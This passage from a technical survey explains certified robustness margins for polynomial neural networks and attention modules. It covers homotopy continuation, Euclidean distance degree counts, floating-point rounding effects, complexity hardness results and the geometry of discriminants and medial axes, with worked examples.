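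The proof now takes much less computing time than it used to. Guillemot and Lairez found that algpath typically took two or three times as many steps as HomotopyContinuation.jl. For 100 paths of a dense cubic system in eight unknowns, algpath took 19 seconds, compared with 6.3 for HomotopyContinuation.jl and 243 for an older certified tracker. The gap was wider on a standard benchmark with 1,048,576 paths, which took algpath 101 hours and HomotopyContinuation.jl 4.

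On that benchmark, algpath also stopped early on 483 paths, while HomotopyContinuation.jl reported two failures. But algpath stops when its 64-bit arithmetic is not precise enough for a proof. An ordinary tracker can follow the wrong path without reporting an error, and Guillemot and Lairez did not check systematically for such errors. *Certifying Galois/monodromy Actions via Homotopy Graphs* (2026) avoids precision failures by using 256 bits throughout, although many of its examples need far fewer.

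Duff and Lee stress that certifying an endpoint does not prove which path led to it. This doesn't matter for a robustness margin, which depends only on the set of endpoints. If the start list is complete for a generic test point and every path ends at a distinct nonsingular solution, it is enough to certify the endpoints and count them, which takes less computation than certifying the paths.

Certified tracking would be more valuable where the count falls short, but both methods assume that the path stays nonsingular all the way to a finite endpoint. For the attention module, a total-degree start has 243 paths, of which 17 lead to critical points. Even after certifying those 17, one would need a separate proof that each of the other 226 diverges.

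### What Algorithm 1 proves

Alexandr and colleagues say that their method yields "provably correct certificates whenever the underlying algebraic problem can be solved" and that homotopy continuation is guaranteed to find all isolated complex solutions. That guarantee holds when the paths are followed exactly and the random constant avoids the exceptional values. Algorithm 1 follows the paths in rounded arithmetic and then applies a tolerance. It does not enclose the endpoints, prove whether each solution is real, or check the number of solutions against the ED degree.

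Its output is therefore a numerically computed margin that is likely to be right but not proved. Alexandr and colleagues also ran tests on networks with planted counterexamples. Such tests can expose a false certificate but cannot rule one out.

Much of what a proof needs is already available. Alexandr and colleagues prove that third classes can be ignored, and they derive the ED degree for several kinds of network, including all those with one hidden layer and generic weights. Their solver includes `certify`. A rigorous version of Algorithm 1 for such networks would certify every endpoint, discard only the boxes proved non-real, and use the lower ends of the distance intervals. It would not certify any radius if the count were below the bound, and it would check singular points separately.

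### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a complete proof covers only the network as an exact mathematical function. The deployed network computes its scores in floating point, whether or not the certifier uses interval arithmetic. The two can classify an input differently near the boundary, where the scores are almost equal.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured the effect on three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier was formally verified and computed with exact fractions, but it assumed that the networks also computed exactly. Murray found false certificates for all three networks, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images found none at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

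Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in floating point. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 digits at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. With a constant of four million, the same kind of change to a classifier of small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

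An exact margin has no slack to absorb small errors, as Lipschitz certificates usually do. Two classes tie at a point at distance γ, so a tiny error can change the predicted class just inside that distance.

A deployed network's rounding errors can also vary, because different hardware or software may add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should target the deployed network, since an attacker can design a network that misbehaves only in certain environments. Running the verifier at full precision does not help, because it still verifies the theoretical network.

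Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole ball and requires the predicted class to lead by more than this bound. The published bound assumes activations, such as ReLUs, that have a Lipschitz constant and introduce no rounding error. Squares and cubes satisfy neither condition, so a polynomial network needs its own error analysis.

Suppose that rounding changes each score by at most η anywhere in the ball, whatever the order of operations. The deployed network then predicts class c wherever c's exact lead is greater than 2η. To account for rounding, the algebraic method computes the nearest point where the lead equals 2η instead of the nearest point where B = 0, which changes only the constant term of B.

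In the example, with η = 0.01, the relevant curve is B = −0.02. The gradient of B at the nearest boundary point has length 8.46, so the new curve is closer to ξ by about 0.02/8.46, or 0.0024, and the radius falls from 1.226 to about 1.224. The radius would shrink more if the gradient were smaller. The same adjustment covers the error that CKKS adds to encrypted computations, if η is large enough to include it.

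## How many critical points a network's boundary has

Knowing the number of critical points makes it possible to check whether a solver has found them all. For a generic test point, this number depends only on the boundary. For many polynomial networks, a formula gives it in terms of the number of inputs, the layer widths and the activation.

### The Euclidean distance degree

Draisma and colleagues define the Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, of a boundary as the number of complex critical points for a generic test point, counting only smooth points. They prove that this number is finite and the same for all generic test points. A flat boundary has ED degree 1, a parabola 3 and an ellipse 4.

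A test point ξ cannot have more isolated critical points than the ED degree, though it can have fewer. The point (−2, 0) in the hyperbola example had three instead of four. The critical-point system has as many equations as unknowns, so over the complex numbers an isolated solution can move or split, but not vanish, when the coefficients change slightly. For example, x² = 0 has the solution 0, and x² + 0.01 = 0 has the two solutions ±0.1i. So if ξ moves slightly to a generic position, the new position has at least as many critical points as ξ had isolated ones. A generic position has exactly as many critical points as the ED degree, so ξ had at most that many isolated ones.

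The bound holds only for isolated critical points. A circle has ED degree 2, but if ξ is its centre, every point of the circle is critical. Alexandr and colleagues state the bound without this restriction.

### One hidden layer

Suppose B has degree d. With two inputs, a critical point satisfies B = 0 and the determinant equation, which holds when x − ξ and ∇B(x) are parallel. Both equations have degree d, so by Bézout's bound they have at most d² isolated common solutions.

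With three inputs, write x − ξ and ∇B as the two rows of a table with three columns. The rows must be parallel.

1. Set the determinant of columns 1 and 2 to zero, and likewise for columns 1 and 3. These are two surfaces of degree d, which meet in a curve of degree d².
2. Part of this curve is unwanted. Both determinants are also zero wherever column 1 is zero, which means x₁ = ξ₁ and ∂B/∂x₁ = 0. That part has degree d − 1.
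3. Removing it leaves a curve of degree d² − d + 1, which equals 1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)².
4. This curve meets the surface B = 0 in d times as many points.

Each further input adds one more power of d − 1. The general bound of Draisma and colleagues for n inputs is

d · [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(n−1)],

and a generic polynomial of degree d reaches it.

The boundary polynomial of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of h powers and a constant, so it is not generic, but it still reaches the bound for generic weights if h is at least n. Generic weights give the largest ED degree that any weights can give, so one example that reaches the bound is enough to prove this. If hidden unit j computes x_j^d, the boundary polynomial is B = α₁x₁^d + … + α_n x_n^d + β, which reaches the bound for generic α. Alexandr and colleagues use this example in a proof for deep networks.

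If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, h takes the place of n. With m for the smaller of the two, Alexandr and colleagues obtain

ED degree = d · [1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)].

| m | Squares (d = 2) | Cubes (d = 3) | Fourth powers (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 52 |
| 8 | 16 | 765 | 13,120 |
| 10 | 20 | 3,069 | 118,096 |
| 784 | 1,568 | 3 × 10²³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁷⁴ |

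For cubes and higher powers, the number of critical points grows exponentially with the width, as Alexandr and colleagues say, but for squares the formula reduces to 2m. A wide network of squares on 28 by 28 images therefore has 1,568 critical points per pair of classes, which a solver could list. A wide network of cubes has too many for any computer to list, but one with only ten hidden units has 3,069.

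Special weights can lower the count. Without biases, B consists only of terms of degree d, and the bound of Draisma and colleagues loses its last term. With three inputs and fifth powers, the bound falls from 105 to 25. For B = x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵, they find 23 critical points. However, without biases the origin becomes a singular point and needs a separate check.

### Why a narrow layer reduces the dimension

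A hidden unit depends on x only through w_j·x. If there are h < n hidden units, the vectors w_j span a space W of at most h dimensions. Moving x perpendicular to W changes no hidden unit, so B stays the same. The boundary is therefore a cylinder, formed by extending a surface in W in all directions perpendicular to W.

The nearest boundary point lies in the direction of W from ξ, since any sideways movement adds distance without changing B. The distance problem therefore has an exact version in m dimensions:

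1. Compute perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_m that span W.
2. Replace ξ by its m coordinates q_j·ξ, and rewrite B in terms of the coordinates y_j = q_j·x.
3. Find the nearest point y in m dimensions.
4. Add the displacement back to ξ in the original space.

For example, take a network with four inputs and

B = ((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2)² + 4((x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2)² − 4.

The two expressions inside the squares are coordinates along perpendicular unit vectors, so in those coordinates the boundary is the ellipse y₁² + 4y₂² = 4. The test point (2, −1.5, 1, −0.5) has coordinates (1/2, 0), the case solved by hand earlier. One of its nearest points on the ellipse is (2/3, 0.943), a displacement of (1/6, 0.943). In the original space, this displacement adds 0.555 to each of the first two inputs and subtracts 0.388 from each of the last two. This gives (2.555, −0.945, 0.612, −0.888) as a nearest boundary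 point, again at a distance of 0.957.

The reduction leaves the ED degree unchanged, because each critical point in m dimensions corresponds to one in n dimensions. But it can greatly reduce the number of paths to track. For 784 inputs and ten cubic units, a total-degree start has 3⁷⁸⁵ paths (more than 10³⁷⁴) before the reduction and 3¹¹ = 177,147 after it. Alexandr and colleagues use the change of coordinates to prove their formula, but their certification algorithm works with all n inputs.

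The same argument applies to a deep network with a narrow first hidden layer, because the later layers depend on the input only through that layer's output.

### Deep networks

With s hidden layers, B has degree D = d^s. If every hidden layer has at least n units, Alexandr and colleagues prove that generic weights give the same count as a generic polynomial of degree D:

D · [1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)^(n−1)].

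Adding layers therefore greatly increases the number of critical points, even when the activation is squaring. With 30 inputs and two layers of at least 30 squaring units each, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ critical points. If the first layer had five units instead, there would be at most 484.

At the other extreme, the first layer has at least n units and every later hidden layer has one. The first layer then produces a single polynomial P(x) of degree d, and the rest of the network computes a one-variable polynomial G of degree d^(s−1) from it. The boundary is where G(P(x)) equals a certain constant. For generic weights, G takes that value at d^(s−1) different numbers t, so the boundary splits into the surfaces P(x) = t. Each has the ED degree of a network with one hidden layer, and the total is

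D · [1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1)].

For a network with two inputs, hidden layers of 2, 1 and 1 units, and squaring as the activation function in every hidden layer, the total number of critical points is 16, compared with 64 for a generic curve of degree 8.

At most eight of these 16 critical points are needed. Any t that is not real gives no real boundary points. Among the real values, only the nearest one above P(ξ) and the nearest one below it matter, because a straight line from ξ to any other level has to cross one of those two first. This leaves at most two conics with four critical points each, and further layers of width one would not increase either number.

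There is no general formula for networks between these extremes, and Alexandr and colleagues computed individual cases. In the table, the "width-one" column gives the number of critical points if every hidden layer after the first had one unit, and the "wide" column gives the number if each of those layers had at least n units.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | d | Width-one | Computed | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
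| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

The order of the layers also matters. With three inputs and cubic activations, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units give 333 critical points, but layers of 2 and 3 units give 81. In the second network the narrow layer comes first, so the boundary is a cylinder over a plane curve of degree 9, and 81 is the full count for such a curve.

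Alexandr and colleagues attribute the reduced counts to these networks because they can produce only a small part of all polynomials of degree D. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a network with eight cubic units and eight inputs has the full 765 critical points, even though its boundary polynomials form a family of at most 73 dimensions and the space of all cubic polynomials in eight variables has 165.

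Four of the computed cases point to a more specific cause. In these, the last hidden layer has n − 1 units and the earlier ones have at least n, and the count is

D · [1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)^(n−1) − (D − D/d)^(n−1)].

This gives 36, 333, 128 and 328, which match the computed values, and it agrees with the proved formula for a single hidden layer. The subtracted term corresponds to critical points that have gone to infinity. Far from the origin, the terms of degree D dominate B, and in this case they form a sum of only n − 1 powers. The boundary has a singular point at infinity in the directions where all of these powers vanish, and this point absorbs some of the critical points. The formula is an inference from this geometry and the four matching values, and Alexandr and colleagues do not state it.

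### Attention modules

An attention module takes a sequence of tokens, such as words, each represented by a list of numbers, and mixes information between them. Let X be a table with t columns, one per token, and e rows, so that there are n = te inputs. The lightning self-attention that Alexandr and colleagues study computes

VX(XᵀAX),

where V and A are tables of weights. The t × t table XᵀAX contains a score for each pair of tokens. Ordinary attention passes these scores through a further function, the softmax, which is not a polynomial. Without it, every output is cubic in the inputs. A final linear layer turns the outputs into two class scores, so B is cubic too.

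The rank of A (the number of independent directions the module uses to compare tokens) and the output dimension (the number of rows of V) limit how complicated the module can be. For each combination of the two, Alexandr and colleagues used monodromy to count the critical points for generic weights, so strictly speaking the counts are lower bounds.

Every module that Alexandr and colleagues tested had fewer critical points than a generic cubic with as many inputs. The module mentioned earlier, with 17 critical points instead of 45, has two tokens of two numbers each, rank 1 and output dimension 1. The largest counts were 479 for eight inputs, where a generic cubic has 765, and 1,155 for ten inputs, where a generic cubic has 3,069. Alexandr and colleagues call the generic cubic a coarse benchmark because an attention boundary lacks many of the cubic's monomials. A comparison with the mixed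 volume would account for the missing monomials.

The effect of the two settings is clearest for two tokens of five numbers each:

| Output dimension | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88 | 183 | 239 | 255 |
| 2 | 56 | 481 | 1,034 | 1,144 | not listed |
| 5 | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | 1,155 |

In the experiments, raising the output dimension above the number of tokens, t, did not change the number of critical points. The outputs form a table with t columns, whose rank cannot exceed t, so extra rows add nothing new. Lengthening tokens generally increased the count more than adding tokens did. For ten inputs with rank 2 and output dimension 2, five tokens of two numbers gave 117 critical points, and two tokens of five numbers gave 481.

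With rank 1 and output dimension 1, the number of critical points can stop growing. It was 12 for every tested module with a single token and 7 for every tested module whose tokens were single numbers. Alexandr and colleagues attribute this to the boundaries being cylinders. That explanation is correct for a single token, because the boundary polynomial is then a product of three linear expressions plus a constant and so depends on only three linear combinations of the inputs.

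If each token is a single number, the boundary polynomial is c‖x‖²(r·x) + β for some vector r and constants c and β. This case needs a different explanation because ‖x‖² involves every input. The boundary is symmetric under rotation about the direction r, so for a generic test point ξ, all critical points lie in the plane through the origin that contains r and ξ. The problem is therefore two-dimensional however many tokens there are.

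These modules are very small, with at most ten inputs. The experiments did not include trained weights or several attention layers in a row.

### How many are real

Usually most of the critical points are not real. Draisma and colleagues give an example from control theory, the boundary between stable and unstable polynomials. For polynomials of degree 7 with leading coefficient 1, this boundary has 21 complex critical points, but when they drew test points from a normal distribution, only 2.66 were real on average.

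Alexandr and colleagues fix the test point and draw the network's weights and biases at random. They assume one hidden layer, whose width tends to infinity, and no output bias, and they divide the output by the square root of the width. The weights and biases are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The variance is 1/n for the input weights and 1 for the hidden biases and output weights. In the limit, B becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

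With one input, the boundary is a finite set of points, all of them critical, so the task is to count the real roots of a random polynomial B. The Kac–Rice formula, from the 1940s, does this by adding up the chance of a root near each x. B has a root in a short interval if its value there is close to zero compared with its slope. The expected number of roots per unit of length is therefore the probability density of B(x) at zero, multiplied by the average size of the slope when B(x) = 0. For this network, it is

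d/√(2d − 1) × 1/(π(1 + x²)).

The second factor integrates to 1 over the whole line, so the expected number of real roots is d/√(2d − 1). For squares (d = 2), this is 1.15. A quadratic almost surely has either two real roots or none, so it has two with probability 0.58. For d = 25, the expected number of real roots is 3.57, compared with 25 complex roots. For every d, half of the expected real roots lie between −1 and 1. Alexandr and colleagues also simulated 1,000 networks with 20,000 hidden units, and the averages agreed with the formula.

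With more inputs, the same method applies to the critical-point equations, with λ as an additional unknown. The formula then also involves the second derivatives of B, and it yields an upper bound instead of an exact value. The expected number of real critical points is at most C·d^(n/2), where C depends on n and ξ but not on d. The number of complex critical points grows like dⁿ, so for large d the expected real count is at most on the order of the square root of the complex count.

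This bound describes what happens as d grows and n stays fixed, whereas designers of encrypted networks keep d small and may have hundreds of inputs. Since C is unspecified and can grow with n, the bound gives no number for such a network. It also does not cover deep networks, attention modules or trained weights.

Having only a few real critical points as candidates does not reduce the solver's work, because homotopy continuation still has to follow the paths to the complex solutions. The amount of computation therefore depends on dⁿ.

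### Whether the count measures difficulty

*Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties* (Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang, 2019) describes the number of critical points as a good indicator of the time needed to solve a nearest-point problem exactly. Alexandr and colleagues treat this number, the ED degree, as an intrinsic measure of the complexity of verification. It is the degree of the polynomial whose roots include the squared margin, so it measures how complicated an exact algebraic expression for the margin has to be. But a certificate needs only a lower bound on the margin, and there may be a way to find one without computing critical points other than the nearest.

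The classic example is finding the matrix of rank at most r that is closest to a given s × s matrix. Draisma and colleagues show that the distance has as many critical points as there are ways to choose r objects from s, which is about 10²⁹ for s = 100 and r = 50. Yet the singular value decomposition, a routine computation, finds the nearest critical point directly. It writes the given matrix as a sum of s simple terms of different sizes. Each critical point keeps r of these terms, and the nearest one keeps the r largest.

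This shortcut depends on how one measures distance. For symmetric 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1, there are 3 critical points if the distance counts all nine entries, and the decomposition finds the nearest. If the distance counts each entry above the diagonal only once, there are 13 critical points, and the decomposition no longer solves the problem.

Quadratic boundaries also have a shortcut. On the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 with ξ = (1/2, 0), the nearest points have λ = −1/8. Adding λB to half the squared distance gives

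½‖x − ξ‖² − B(x)/8 = (3/8)x₁² − x₁/2 + 5/8,

which is never less than 11/24. On the boundary B is zero, so half the squared distance is at least 11/24 there, and the margin is at least √(11/12). That is the exact margin, and the proof uses only one value of λ and none of the other critical points.

Such a λ exists for every quadratic boundary whose nearest point p is smooth. Almost every line through p meets the boundary at one other point, and none of these points is closer to ξ than p. The combined function therefore cannot curve downward in any direction, so p is its minimum. Finding the margin then only requires searching for a single number λ, even for a wide quadratic network on images with 1,568 critical points.

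Even for homotopy continuation, the running time may not follow the ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues timed their certifier on cubic networks with eight inputs. It averaged 5.4 to 5.8 seconds per test point with six hidden units, where there are 189 critical points, and 4.5 to 4.6 seconds with ten hidden units, where there are 765. A likely reason is that both boundary polynomials contain the same monomials, so the solver starts the same number of paths for each. For the narrower network, most of these paths diverge. Reducing the narrower network's problem to six dimensions first would probably have made it the faster of the two.

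No shortcut can work for every polynomial network unless all problems in the class NP have fast algorithms, which most researchers doubt. Two layers of squares are enough to show this. Take positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_n with sum A, and ask whether they can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Now let

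B(x) = (x₁² − 1)² + … + (x_n² − 1)² + (a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n)² − 1/(8A²).

If an equal split exists, setting x_j to 1 for one group and −1 for the other makes all the squares zero, so B is negative at that point. If no equal split exists, B is positive everywhere. This is because B could be zero or negative only if every x_j were so close to 1 or −1 that the weighted sum was within 0.36 of a nonzero whole number, and the square of that sum would then be large enough on its own to make B positive. Since B is positive at ξ = 0, the margin there is finite if an equal split exists and infinite otherwise. A fast method for computing every such margin would therefore solve the partition problem.

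Most published hardness results concern reachability, the related problem of deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, lists reachability as ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activations. For these activations, reachability is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

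Verification can also be hard when the ED degree is low. Alexandr and colleagues point out that within each region where a ReLU network is linear, its boundary is flat and has ED degree 1. But the number of regions can be huge. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that reachability is NP-hard even for small ReLU networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

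Results from 2026 show that the difficulty persists when the weights are random or uncertain. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) adds random noise to every weight and bias before verification. According to the summary in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), no verifier can always give an answer, always be correct, and run in expected polynomial time on such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

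Wurm studies networks whose weights are known only to within a small range, for example because of hardware faults. Verification then has to consider every combination of weights and inputs, and it becomes ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with the identity activation. For any fixed weights, such a network is a linear classifier, whose boundary has ED degree 1. The problem is hard because the uncertain weights of successive layers multiply one another.

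Narrow layers do not guarantee easy verification either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide are Turing-complete on convex input spaces if they run repeatedly on their own output, so they can carry out any computation a computer program can. In a polynomial network, a first layer of four units reduces the distance problem to four dimensions but does not limit the degree. The bound on the number of critical points then grows like D⁴, or d^(4s), which is exponential in the number of layers.

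## How the candidates change with the test point and the weights

The ED degree is the number of complex critical points at almost every test point. It does not determine how many of them are real or which is nearest, and both can change as the test point moves. The ED degree itself can change with the weights.

### Where critical points merge

The ED discriminant is the set of test points at which two critical points merge. For the parabola x₂ = x₁² it takes only a few lines to find. A boundary point (t, t²) is critical for the test point (a, h) when

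2t³ + (1 − 2h)t − a = 0.

This cubic has a repeated root exactly when 27a² = 2(2h − 1)³. This equation defines a curve with a cusp at (0, 1/2). Test points above the curve have three real critical points and those below it have one. Draisma and colleagues note that nineteenth-century geometers studied such curves and called them evolutes.

In general, solutions of the critical-point equations merge where the matrix of partial derivatives with respect to x and λ is not invertible. Alexandr and colleagues add the condition that its determinant is zero, then eliminate x and λ, which leaves a condition on the test point alone. For the hyperbola of the small quadratic network, the result is a polynomial D of degree 6 in the two coordinates of the test point. On the horizontal axis it reduces to

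D(u, 0) = 27u⁶ + 54u⁵ − 126u⁴ − 334u³ − 132u² − 12u − 152.

Two of the four critical points are real where D is negative, as at (0, 0), and all four are real where D is positive, as at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). D is zero at (−2, 0). As the test point moves to the right through (−2, 0), two real critical points meet at (−0.8, 0.4) and become a complex pair. The nearest critical point, at distance 1.226, is not one of these two.

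When exactly two critical points merge, the merged point cannot be the nearest point on the boundary. Near it, the squared distance changes like s³, where s is the position along the boundary measured from the merged point, so there are closer points on one side. With more than two inputs, this happens along one direction of the boundary. The nearest point can be a merged one only if at least three critical points meet there.

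The ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 has such test points. *Offset Hypersurfaces and Persistent Homology of Algebraic Varieties* (Horobeţ and Weinstein, 2018) computes its discriminant, which also has degree 6. On the horizontal axis the discriminant becomes (4u² − 9)³, so the discriminant curve meets the axis at u = ±3/2. For the test point (3/2, 0), three critical points merge at (2, 0), the nearest boundary point, at distance 1/2.

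A triple solution is sensitive to rounding error. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the equations can shift the three copies by roughly its cube root, a few millionths, and the shifts can be imaginary. An imaginary shift of this size can exceed the default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for treating a solution as real. Unless the solver recovers the lost accuracy, Algorithm 1 could discard all three copies and return the only other critical point, (−2, 0), at distance 3.5.

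### Regions with different numbers of real solutions

Real critical points appear and disappear in pairs, because non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) illustrates this with the ellipse, where two of the four critical points are real outside the discriminant curve and all four are real inside it. If the ED degree is odd, a generic test point has an odd number of real critical points, and therefore at least one. If the solver returns no real solutions for such a point, its output is wrong.

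This applies to the attention module with four inputs because it has 17 critical points. Alexandr and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of the module's four-dimensional space of test points, including the slice with 15,000 sampled points described earlier. They coloured each test point by its number of real critical points. The slices divide into regions with different odd numbers of real critical points, and the borders between the regions trace the discriminant.

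A square grid of 15,000 points has about 122 points on a side, so such a map could miss a region narrower than the grid spacing. The number of real critical points matters most for a local search, because more of them may mean more wrong points where the search can stop.

Some discriminants don't divide the space. If the boundary consists of two crossing lines, the critical points are the perpendicular projections onto each line, and they merge only when the test point is where the lines cross. Draisma and colleagues describe a larger case, finding the nearest matrix of limited rank. There the real part of the discriminant has two fewer dimensions than the space, so it can't separate regions, and for a real matrix every critical point is real.

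### Two equally near points

The medial axis is the set of points with more than one nearest boundary point. Neither the medial axis nor the discriminant contains the other. For the ellipse, the test point (1/2, 0) is on the medial axis because (2/3, 0.943) and (2/3, −0.943) are both nearest boundary points. These are separate solutions, and the discriminant polynomial equals −512 at the test point, so the test point is not on the discriminant. For the hyperbola, the test point (−2, 0) is on the discriminant because two solutions merge, but it is not on the medial axis because it has only one nearest boundary point.

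Horobeţ and Weinstein also study a larger set, which contains every test point that has at least two critical points at the same distance, whether or not those are the nearest. For the ellipse, this set includes both coordinate axes. For example, the test point (0, 1/2) has two critical points at distance 2.08, which are the farthest points on the ellipse, and its nearest point is (0, 1).

The elimination method computes a polynomial whose roots are the squared distances to the critical points. A repeated root can mean either that two critical points have merged or that two separate ones are equally far from the test point, and one has to recover the points to tell these cases apart. At (−2, 0) the repeated root is 1.6 and comes from a merger, while for the ellipse at (1/2, 0) it is 11/12 and comes from symmetry.

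### The margin never jumps

If the test point moves by a distance s, the margin changes by at most s. Let the test point move from ξ to ξ′, and suppose first that the classifier predicts the same class at both. Let p be the boundary point nearest to ξ. By the triangle inequality, p is at most γ(ξ) + s away from ξ′, so

γ(ξ′) ≤ γ(ξ) + s.

The same inequality holds with ξ and ξ′ exchanged. If ξ and ξ′ have different classes, the open balls of radius γ(ξ) around ξ and γ(ξ′) around ξ′ can't overlap, because the classifier assigns a different class to each ball. The two margins then add up to at most s, so they differ by at most s.

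The nearest point can jump when the test point moves slightly, even though the margin changes continuously. On the ellipse, moving the test point from just above (1/2, 0) to just below it makes the nearest point jump from (2/3, 0.943) to (2/3, −0.943), a distance of 1.89, while the margin stays close to 0.957.

Jumps cannot happen close to a smooth boundary. *Voronoi Cells of Varieties* calls the distance from the boundary to its medial axis the reach, and every test point closer to the boundary than the reach has a single nearest point on it. The reach of the ellipse is 1/2. *Computing geometric feature sizes for algebraic manifolds* (2022) computes a reach of about 0.644 for a Cassini oval, a peanut-shaped curve of degree 4 whose medial axis is three segments on the coordinate axes.

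### Accuracy and reuse

Rounding a test point by 10⁻⁷ changes its margin by at most 10⁻⁷, even on the discriminant. The positions of critical points can be far more sensitive. Moving the ellipse's test point from (3/2, 0) to (1.4999, 0) replaces the nearest point (2, 0) with two nearest points, each about 0.0115 away from it. This distance is more than a hundred times the test point's movement, while the margin grows by only 0.0001. A solver can therefore locate the nearest point poorly and still compute the radius well, as long as it doesn't lose the solution.

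The earlier fix for the double solution at (−2, 0), using a nearby test point and subtracting the distance moved, also relies on this stability. The same fix works for the other exceptions that *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants* (2025) lists, where there are infinitely many critical points or some of them move to a singular point or to infinity. For example, every point on the unit circle is critical for its centre. The margin at the nearby point (0.01, 0) is 0.99, so 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 is a certified radius for the centre. The fix doesn't help with cusps, because a cusp can be the nearest boundary point for a whole region of test points.

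The same subtraction gives a certified radius for nearby inputs without further solving. A certified radius of 1.2264 at (−2, 0) implies a certified radius of at least 1.0264 for every input within 0.2 of that point. This bound can be well below the true margin. For example, (−2.2, 0) is further from the boundary, and its true margin is about 1.42. The method doesn't save any solving if the inputs are further apart than their margins.

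A parameter homotopy has to follow all the stored solutions from one test point to the next, not just the nearest critical point, because a different critical point becomes the nearest when the path crosses the medial axis. For example, suppose the ellipse's test point moves from (0, 1/2) to (0, −1/2). The nearest point at the start, (0, 1), remains a critical point throughout, but by the end it is 1.5 away, while (0, −1) is only 0.5 away.

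### One equation for a quadratic boundary

For a network with one hidden layer of squares, the whole system reduces to a single equation in λ. Write

B(x) = x·Ax + b·x + q,

where A is a symmetric n × n matrix, b is a vector and q is a number. The gradient is 2Ax + b, so the first critical-point equation becomes

(I + 2λA)x = ξ − λb,

where I is the identity matrix.

A symmetric matrix has n perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue σᵢ. Turning the axes to these directions leaves distances unchanged and removes products of different coordinates from B. Completing the square then removes the linear term from every coordinate with a nonzero eigenvalue. Let yᵢ and uᵢ be the new coordinates of x and ξ. The boundary polynomial now has one of three forms:

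- Σσᵢyᵢ² + S, where S is a nonzero constant
- Σσᵢyᵢ² + τy₀, where τ is nonzero and y₀ is a coordinate that does not appear among the squares
- Σσᵢyᵢ²

The coordinates no longer interact. Each one in the sum satisfies (1 + 2λσᵢ)yᵢ = uᵢ, and y₀ = u₀ − λτ. Substituting these into B = 0 gives

Σ σᵢuᵢ² / (1 + 2λσᵢ)² + R(λ) = 0,

where R(λ) is S, τ(u₀ − λτ) or 0, depending on the form.

To count the solutions, let r be the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues. Terms with equal eigenvalues share a denominator, so multiplying by r factors, each squared, clears the fractions. The product of these squared factors has degree 2r in λ. The resulting polynomial has degree 2r with a constant S and 2r + 1 with the linear term. With neither, one squared factor cancels in each remaining term, so the degree is 2r − 2. For a generic test point, each root gives one critical point, so these degrees are the ED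 degrees.

This is Theorem 4.6 of Alexandr and colleagues. They distinguish the cases by the rank of a larger matrix M, which has A in one corner, b/2 along two edges and q in the opposite corner. The rank of M equals that of A for squares alone, exceeds it by one for the form with S, and exceeds it by two for the form with τ.

| Boundary in the plane | Example of B | r | Critical points |
|---|---|---|---|
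| Ellipse or hyperbola | x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Parabola | x₁² − x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| Circle | x₁² + x₂² − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two parallel lines | x₁² − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two crossing lines | x₁² − 4x₂² | 2 | 2 |

As shown earlier, a single λ is enough to identify the nearest point, and the equation also shows where to look for it. This λ is usually a root that makes every factor 1 + 2λσᵢ positive, because ½‖x − ξ‖² + λB(x) then curves upward in every direction. In the range of λ where all the factors are positive, the left side of the equation decreases as λ increases, so there is at most one root, and bisection will find it if it exists.

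For the hyperbola, the eigenvalues are about 3.09 and −8.09, and the factors are positive for λ between −0.162 and 0.062. The solutions for the test point (−2, 0) have λ = −0.145, −0.2 and 0.345. Only −0.145 is in this range, and it corresponds to the nearest point.

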